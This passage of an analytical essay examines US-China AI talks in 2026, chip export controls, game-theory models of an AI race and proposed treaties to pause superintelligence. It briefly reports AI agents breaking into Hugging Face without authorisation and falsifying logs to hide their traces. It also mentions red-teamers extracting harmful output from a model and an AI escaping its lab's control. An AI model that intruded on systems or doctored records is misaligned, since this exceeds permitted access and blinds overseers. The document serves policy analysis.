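Interest returned in the spring of 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model so good at breaking into computer systems that it alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Neither side's official summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. But China soon confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*,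 reported on 24 September that the first round had just taken place.

By then Xi was in Washington for a state visit. When it ended, each government published its own list of results, in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both lists include a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The two governments disagreed on what to call the technology. Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. When reporters asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American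 wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but it kept writing "artificial intelligence".

The results of the Washington visit included no limits on anyone's AI. Trump said the day after the visit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi was more cautious, saying that AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

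### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Within hours, BigGo Finance published *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in the account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, published in Global Times (2026). In that account, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The American side did not publish an account that day.

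On 20 November Trump told reporters in the White House that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He said the trouble with superintelligence is that "it may be too super". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had clearly changed his tone since ruling out brakes two months earlier, but there is no sign that the two sides had agreed on the phrase "minimum guardrails". "Joint guardrails" was Trump's own term for what the Chinese side called coordination.

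Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions, and that AI should not be allowed to carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington: name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
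| Washington: the term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording |
| Washington: incidents | A communication channel | A communication channel |
| Shenzhen: safety | Joint guardrails, with no details | More communication and coordination |
| Shenzhen: human control | A human takes part in any major military action | AI always remains under human control |

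If Bessent is right, the Shenzhen understanding goes well beyond the one in Lima, because it covers every major operation, not only nuclear ones. Its effect depends on what counts as "major" and as "involved", since even an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 200 targets is involved. Xi's formula covers civilian AI too, but it is even vaguer, and in Xinhua's account he did not connect it to weapons.

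As of 21 November, neither government had published a text. Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami. They will also have to discuss a delayed deal on tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January, which will leave less time for the guardrails.

### The chip rule of 16 November

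Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule also covers chips outside China, to stop Chinese companies from training models in foreign data centres on rented chips that they may not buy. The best chip that China may still buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent says that Chinese firms have ordered few H200s because they are trying to develop their own chips.

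China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November, so it could retaliate simply by letting the ban return. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing would do better to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team.

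Bessent defends the controls as a safety measure, arguing that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people already use in cyberattacks. Another argument for the controls does not depend on trusting the Americans. The fewer countries that can train the most capable systems, the fewer have to agree on limits. Chinese commentators reply that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency (Asia Times, 2026). Trump, who partly agrees, said after Shenzhen that he wanted to sell China only older chips, but that if America sold none, the Chinese would "make them themselves". Once they can do so, the United States will no longer be able to bargain with access to its chips, and any future treaty that relied on a few chipmakers to monitor who has computing power would be harder to enforce.

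The United States could relax the controls in exchange for Chinese commitments on safety, but chips already sold would keep working even if China broke those commitments. The exchanges that diplomats considered in 1946 had the same flaw, because the Soviet Union would have had to give up secrecy that it could never get back. Such a deal would also be unpopular in Washington, where Democrats gained seats in November's elections. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for stricter controls when the new Congress meets in January.

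### What is on the agenda

Before Shenzhen, Bessent listed three subjects for the dialogue: warning each other of serious incidents, comparing how they test advanced models before release, and keeping human judgement in command of the technology. The channel for incident warnings is the furthest along, but Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

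VOA, the American government's foreign broadcaster, put this problem to several analysts. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would start with AI agents that gain unauthorised access to computers in either country. Almost 700 agents running on OpenAI's models did this during a test in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide their traces by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would look for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command.

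Triolo adds that each government must first make its own AI companies report incidents, since it cannot warn a rival about an incident it doesn't know about. The companies might be reluctant, because a report could reveal how their systems work.

The channel would be most useful when a machine did something that looked like an act of war. According to a text published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, governments with little trust in each other could easily mistake an AI cyber incident for intentional escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar danger, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. But a hotline only helps if somebody answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

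The two governments are not discussing which future to aim for or how fast to pursue it. This may be sensible, because a dispute about humanity's future could ruin a useful agreement about hospitals. But the two countries have most of the computing power, and if their governments never discuss which future to aim for, their companies will probably decide it by default.

The talks are a simple arrangement in which two presidents decide, both must consent, and either can stop coming. Neither government has announced any means of checking what the other does, and for the moment there is little to check. The arrangement is easy to revise but may not last, since it depends on two men. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The rest of the world has no part in the talks, not even China's partners in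 WAICO.

### What the relationship can bear

Analysts in the two countries largely agree that the talks cannot achieve much. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the limit. China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and a country in that position is unlikely to accept rules that would keep it second. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), which the conservative Heritage Foundation wrote after the Beijing summit, predicts that future meetings will limit risks without resolving any core conflict.

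Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called Shenzhen the friendliest of the year's meetings, but he did not expect summits to change the relationship in substance and warned against "excessive illusions". He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States must take concrete steps to undo the harm from its latest measures. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was more hopeful. He noted that Trump had kept to his course after his party's election losses, and said that officials should now carry out what the presidents had agreed. In May, a research centre at Fudan University (2026) had already called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Academics in China rarely contradict their president's foreign policy in the state press, so Zhu's caution is probably more informative than his colleagues' optimism.

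Even so, expectations have risen a little. In May, Aalok Mehta of CSIS saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, but the talks began four months later. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University considers a conversation about risks the easiest thing to achieve, and that is roughly what the two governments have achieved. Getting further would require at least one of them to make a sacrifice, such as delaying a powerful system, in the belief that the other would do the same.

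### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, examines when a competitor can take precautions without losing the race. In its model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (enough to rule out a disaster). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

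A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins safely, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's strength, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The weaker team can still win if it sets its safety just below *s* − *d*, and it can then expect a payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting corners therefore pays when

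*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > *d*/*e*.

So the leader can afford a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the other team would overtake it. Here are the results for two leads and two levels of enmity:

| Lead *d* | Enmity *e* | Safety *d*/*e* | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
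| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

The model is more useful for comparing policies than for forecasting, because nobody knows how to measure *d* or *e* for real countries. Export controls are an attempt to increase *d*. If they doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity stayed at 0.5, the risk would fall from 60 to 20 per cent, but if they also doubled enmity, it would return to 60 per cent. Talks are an attempt to reduce *e*, and halving it would lower the risk as much as doubling the lead, at least until safety reaches its maximum.

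The lead helps only if the leader gives up some of it to improve safety. In the model, the leader always does this because it fears a disaster as much as anyone. Trump has repeatedly dismissed such fears, and in September he opposed new guardrails to preserve the American lead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra rivals tend to increase the danger and, to their surprise, that extra information does too. Both effects show up in a simple case. Let each team's capability fall at random between 0 and 0.6, and set enmity at 1. The model then gives these average risks:

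| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 70% | 88% |
| Every team knows every capability | 80% | 90% |

When more teams compete, the top two are usually closer together, so the leader has less room for caution. Information about the teams' relative positions makes the race more dangerous, because teams that know they are nearly tied will cut almost all their precautions, while a team that doesn't know its position has less reason to take risks.

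OpenAI's closest competitors are other American companies, so how careful it can be may depend on its lead over Anthropic or Google. An agreement between the United States and China would do little to ease that competition unless it also bound the American companies.

Sharing information between governments has benefits that the model leaves out, although the model's result about information seems to count against openness. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments may therefore judge the balance of power differently, and go to war because each expects to win. Better information would reduce that danger even if it made the race tighter. The kind of information also matters. News that a certain kind of training produced a dangerous system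 helps a rival avoid the same accident. Test results are riskier to share, since they also show how capable a model is.

### Two games

The race model assumes the teams cannot make a deal. Whether two governments could keep a deal depends on what they want most. Suppose each can either restrain its AI development or race. In each cell of the tables, the first number is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

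In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to race while the other holds back:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so both race and end up with 2, although both would have preferred 3. Talking doesn't help, because each side would break its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own. An agreement needs penalties and a reliable way to detect cheating.

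In an assurance game, each side would most like both to hold back:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each government now does better by matching the other's choice, whether that is to hold back or to race. Trust is enough to make an agreement last, but without it both will still race. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

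The two governments' statements fit different games on different subjects. On military decisions, both describe an assurance game. Neither wants a machine to start a war, even if the other side's machines could. On the technology as a whole, Trump usually describes a prisoner's dilemma, or something even more competitive. He has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies that winning alone is better than any joint arrangement. His remark that superintelligence may be "too super" fits an assurance game instead, because building it first brings no advantage if nobody can control it. Xi's statements about human control and coordination also mostly describe an assurance game.

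However, a government in a prisoner's dilemma would also talk as if it were in an assurance game, because it would gain if the other side believed it and slowed down. American officials suspect China of doing this, and according to Sullivan, the Chinese suspect America of the same. Their behaviour doesn't show which game they are in either, because two sides that don't trust each other race in both.

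Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: the rival may win, the fear of falling behind may lead to a war, and the winner may lose control of the superintelligence it built. The first danger is a reason to race harder, but the third makes racing alone a much worse outcome than it appears in the first table, because a superintelligence that escaped from an American laboratory would harm Americans too. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Governments that took such answers seriously would probably find themselves in the assurance game. A government that expects to keep control will see a prisoner's dilemma, so an exchange of test results that convinced it otherwise could do more for cooperation than a promise.

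Rivals who face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can cooperate, because each can punish the other's cheating in the next round. The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this with nuclear arms. Cooperation on superintelligence would be harder if the first country to build it gained a decisive advantage, since there might be no next round in which to punish cheating.

### Whether there is a race

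Both games assume that China wants superintelligence and is trying to get it. Scott Kennedy, a specialist on the Chinese economy at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "multiple races", and that theirs is to spread AI through factories, robots and household devices. The Americans are the ones racing towards AGI. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they worry that the United States will provoke it into doing so. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A Chinese official who read this recommendation could reasonably decide that China needed such a programme too.

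Investment also suggests that China is not racing to build superintelligence. The newspaper reported in May that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. But Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, thinks that China fell behind because it lacked computing power, not because it chose to, and says that some heads of Chinese laboratories fear they will never catch up. Some Chinese companies are open about their ambitions. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that Americans in the field find it hard to believe that China isn't pursuing AGI, and raises the possibility of a hidden programme. According to the Los Angeles Times, though,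 most insiders believe that Beijing's focus on applications is genuine.

The strongest version of the objection is that calling the competition a race helps to make it one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it discourages caution and makes rivals of people who need to work together. Such talk is harmless in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would race anyway, but it can decide the outcome of an assurance game, where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. An American president who hears every week that China is racing may put the chance of Chinese restraint at 30 per cent when it is really 60, and with the numbers in the second table he would then choose to race. His decision would give China a good reason to race too, making the warnings true.

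The objection does not apply to the whole rivalry, because the two countries do compete over chips, cyberattacks and military power, and would do so whatever the rivalry was called. But the evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is much weaker than American officials usually suggest, and they have made this kind of mistake before. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap". By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had convinced American intelligence that the Soviet Union had only a few such missiles. The United States built a thousand Minuteman missiles anyway, and the Soviet Union later built more than a thousand long-range missiles of its own.

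## Proposed treaties to postpone superintelligence

The talks between Washington and Beijing do not cover how fast either country may build more capable AI. Since the autumn of 2025, people outside government have proposed a worldwide ban on superintelligence, a draft treaty with numerical limits, and a set of tools for slowing AI development later. No government has adopted any of these proposals, but they show what a binding agreement on pace would have to contain.

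### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call to prohibit superintelligence (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

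The demand is a one-sentence call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, as calling this "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But the proposal is stricter than Russell suggests, because a company that met every safety requirement would still have to wait for public support.

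The statement in effect sets a rule for a world decision, but no body exists to apply it. Certifying that the first condition had been met would require someone to choose which scientists to ask and how many must agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. A government eager to proceed could call the other 62 per cent a broad consensus, while a more cautious government could object that no regulator would license an airliner on such a vote. The UN's AI panel could report what scientists think, but it has no licensing power.

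The second condition does not specify which public must agree. If a worldwide majority were enough, a few populous countries could approve a risk for everyone else, but if every country had to agree, a single country with a public opposed to lifting the prohibition could keep it in place permanently. The two conditions are also only a minimum, because the text does not require anyone to lift the prohibition once both are met.

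It is not even clear which AIs would be prohibited. The statement's preface describes superintelligence as AI that beats all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release says "most". An AI that beat everybody at two thirds of such tasks would be illegal only under the press release's definition. The statement probably gained signatures by leaving this open, but a treaty would have to settle it.

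### A draft with numbers in it

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California published the full text of a proposed treaty, with a commentary on each of its fifteen articles. MIRI's leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for this ability, so the treaty would treat any unauthorised training beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The Baruch Plan would have treated unlicensed uranium mines in the same way.

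The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs while training an AI:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and the developer may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
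| More than 10²³ on a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

These limits are lower than the amount of computation used to train today's most advanced models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴. Under the limits, people could keep using those models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues would rather limit AI systems' abilities than their training computation, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. They describe their figures as guesses that need further study.

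Under the draft, anyone with computing power equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors monitor. Members would have 120 days to find and declare all such clusters. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing AI systems for customers. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the treaty.

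### What inspectors could find

A hidden cluster's size determines how much harm it could do and how hard it is to find. The table lists the draft's estimates for reaching its upper limit alongside the time the same chips would need for a run a hundred times larger.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
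| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Very difficult |

The plan looks quite workable on these figures. Big data centres use as much electricity as a small city and show up on satellite images, while the sites that inspectors might miss compute too slowly to matter. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Old chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

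Once inspectors have found the chips, they must check what the owners are doing with them. Training currently requires far more data traffic between chips than running a finished system does, so slow cables can prevent training while still allowing finished systems to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Security features built into the chips might eventually replace the inspectors, but the paper estimates that these will take another two to five years. Military and intelligence sites would get lighter inspections. This may be necessary to get governments to sign, but these sites are also where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

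The table's figures hold only if training does not become more efficient. In recent years, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. 1,000 hidden chips could then do in 12 days what now takes them three years. A model as capable as today's banned ones would need only 10²² operations, which 16 unmonitored chips can perform in a week.

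The draft also restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of more efficient chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting science, but argue that without these restrictions, limits on chips would stop working within a few years.

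This is the hardest part to verify. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, auditors inside selected organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. The leading companies employ a manageable number of technical staff, roughly 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on an entirely different approach to AI.

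The draft controls training much more closely than use, because in August 2025 existing systems did not seem able to do much AI research themselves. This is another weakness, and it has grown since then. By July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter warning that those companies believed they could be close to automating such research. If the systems now running can find better training methods, a treaty would also have to monitor what people ask them to do, which Scher and colleagues concede would be more invasive and might prove impossible.

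### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Every decision would need the consent of both, and each could veto the technical body that runs the inspections. The two could admit other countries to the council later. Until then, they could amend the treaty between themselves, and the treaty's other members could only make recommendations and attend a conference every three years.

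Scher and colleagues argue that this is realistic. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A longer pause therefore requires both countries to take part, as well as pressure on everyone else.

The double veto would let the United States and China each block short-notice inspections of suspected secret sites on its own territory, because the council would have to approve such visits by consensus. The paper cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model for this procedure, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Under the draft, the two strongest members would have to rely on their own spies to check on each other. The draft gives both countries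 a separate right to verify compliance independently, which partly acknowledges the problem.

Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans and could escalate to military force. Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, even in a country that had never joined. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, and the United States and China would each take part in reviewing their own attacks.

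Scher and colleagues treat such attacks as self-defence, which the UN Charter permits. Lawyers who accept self-defence before an attack usually require that the attack be imminent. The draft would allow a strike when a training run, rather than an attack, is imminent, and the two sides would be arguing about whether the run is as dangerous as an attack.

A country could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its chip clusters, and it could still be bombed afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. This would make joining nearly irreversible for a country like Brazil. But the United States and China could leave whenever they liked, since nobody could take their chips away without a war.

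### The path to adoption

The authors do not expect governments to sign soon. They sketch six stages, which they present as a hypothetical path:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be first to attack power grids, hospitals or elections with AI.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance.
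3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The treaty enters into force.
5. The world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

By November 2026 the two governments had completed none of these stages, though the incident channel they agreed on in September would fit into the second. Most of what the first two stages require would be useful even if the treaty never came into force. The third is a much bigger step, because the parties would have to decide how much computing power to give up. The United States would lose the chance to extend its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, and China would lose the chance to catch up, while American companies could keep running the more capable models they had already trained.

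### How a pause should end

Negotiators usually put more effort into starting a restriction than into ending it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined earlier treaties on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. Most include rules for how an unhappy member can leave, but none lists criteria for ending the restrictions once they have achieved their purpose.

The MIRI draft does not list any conditions in its articles either. In the accompanying text, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as years of successes in alignment research (work on making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend), expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Their list does not include public support, which is one of the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence.

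Finke grades several ways of ending a pause and gives the most weight to "accuracy", which means that the restrictions end when the danger has really passed.

| Ending | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expiry date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Proof of progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
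| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

A fixed expiry date prevents disputes about when the pause ends, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safe. Companies that expected the pause to lapse could also spend its last year preparing, so that the race would immediately resume at full speed.

A safety test addresses the danger itself, if anyone can design one. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded, but no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have lifted its restrictions too early. Companies with billions at stake would also work hard to pass the treaty's test, and might do so without becoming safe. Finke rates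 the accuracy of safety tests as "high", which is probably too generous, at least for tests that exist now.

Finke considers a vote by the member governments when the agreement is about to expire. This would show whether they still want the agreement, but not whether the technology is safe. A public vote would not show that either, but it would be more useful for finding out whether people want superintelligence at all, which no test can settle. The Statement on Superintelligence is better designed on this point than either treaty proposal because it requires both scientific agreement and public consent.

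The proposals differ in what happens if the parties cannot agree on changing the limits. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members had not accepted any by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A government that expected to win the race could therefore reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to end. In the MIRI draft, the limits continue until both the United States and China agree to change them, so a government that expected to lose could keep them in force indefinitely. The MIRI default is safer if the main fear is an irreversible disaster. But a government will hesitate to sign something its rival can make permanent, and a five-year agreement would be worth more than an indefinite one if states would sign only the shorter one.

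Finke would let a country withdraw on four months' notice instead of the draft's twelve. Finke bases the figure on the fastest construction of a major AI data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have just enough time to leave and stay ahead. The clause would also give a member that wanted to race a respectable way to leave. Finke would drop it if no outsider could catch up.

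### Slowing down without stopping

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a milder proposal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

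A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to a count in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff, and Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

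Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024". He objected that it opens with AI's potential to create a better future, when many experts see a serious chance that AI will destroy civilisation. He also said the "security measures" the letter mentions would be useless against a superintelligence. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is soft but thinks fewer important people would have signed a blunter letter. He is probably right, and even the modest request has some value, because if secure chips take two to five years to develop, a government that starts only when it needs them will be too late.

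The letter is also evidence that these companies are in an assurance game, in which reliable verification and a little trust are enough for cooperation. Its signatories say that no company or country can easily slow down alone, which implies that at least some of them would slow down if the others did. Signing a letter is easy, however, and companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law, as one of the OpenAI signatories noted.

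Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The other two steps require agreement from other companies and governments, and Anthropic has a strong commercial incentive to keep going until they agree. State lawmakers also pressed the companies to coordinate. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

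The American government has refused to slow AI development. Trump ruled it out in September, and he did not mention limits on development when he later spoke of "joint guardrails". China's position is less explicit. Xi's insistence on human control could in principle justify a pause, but China's published accounts of the 2026 summits contain no limit on its own development. The letter asked Washington for help because companies cannot slow development alone, but Washington has so far given no sign that it will help.

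### Objections and replies

The usual objection to a pause is that someone will cheat. Scher and colleagues reply that a large project needs chips, electricity and many people, any of which could reveal it. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments did not understand its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The defection supports the draft's offer of asylum to whistleblowers, but the case also shows how long a determined state can keep a secret. A secret project would need far less time to produce a superintelligence.

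Others worry more about enforcement than about cheating, because a treaty that lets two governments track chips, question scientists and bomb data centres would give them powers they could easily abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider the alternative worse, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. The comparison is fair, but it does not justify a council of two. A larger council that could overrule one member would be less open to abuse, and Scher and colleagues leave it out mainly because they think the United States and China would never accept it.

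A pause would also delay whatever good superintelligence might do. The proponents reply that people could keep using existing AI and develop new medical and scientific tools, and that no benefit justifies a 10 per cent risk of extinction. As a rough test of this reply, suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would immediately end all death. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. A 10 per cent risk of extinction is equivalent to 820 million expected deaths, or about 13 years of ordinary ones. A pause that removed the whole risk would therefore save lives on balance among people now alive if it lasted less than 13 years, or less than 33 years if the risk were 25 per cent. Scher and colleagues think that a pause may have to last for decades, so at the lower risk they need a further premise. They could add that extinction would also prevent every future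 generation, or that superintelligence is unlikely to end death so quickly.

The last worry is that the pause might never end. One OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" promised to resist a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Inspectors would have jobs to protect, any accident would be an argument for waiting, and no amount of research can prove that something unprecedented is safe. Scher and colleagues answer that governments can always shorten a long pause but cannot undo a disaster. However, shortening it would require the two governments in charge to agree. Premature collapse still seems the greater danger. Arms treaties between great powers have tended to last until one of them found a limit too inconvenient, as Japan did with the Washington Naval Treaty and the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

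### Whether waiting settles anything

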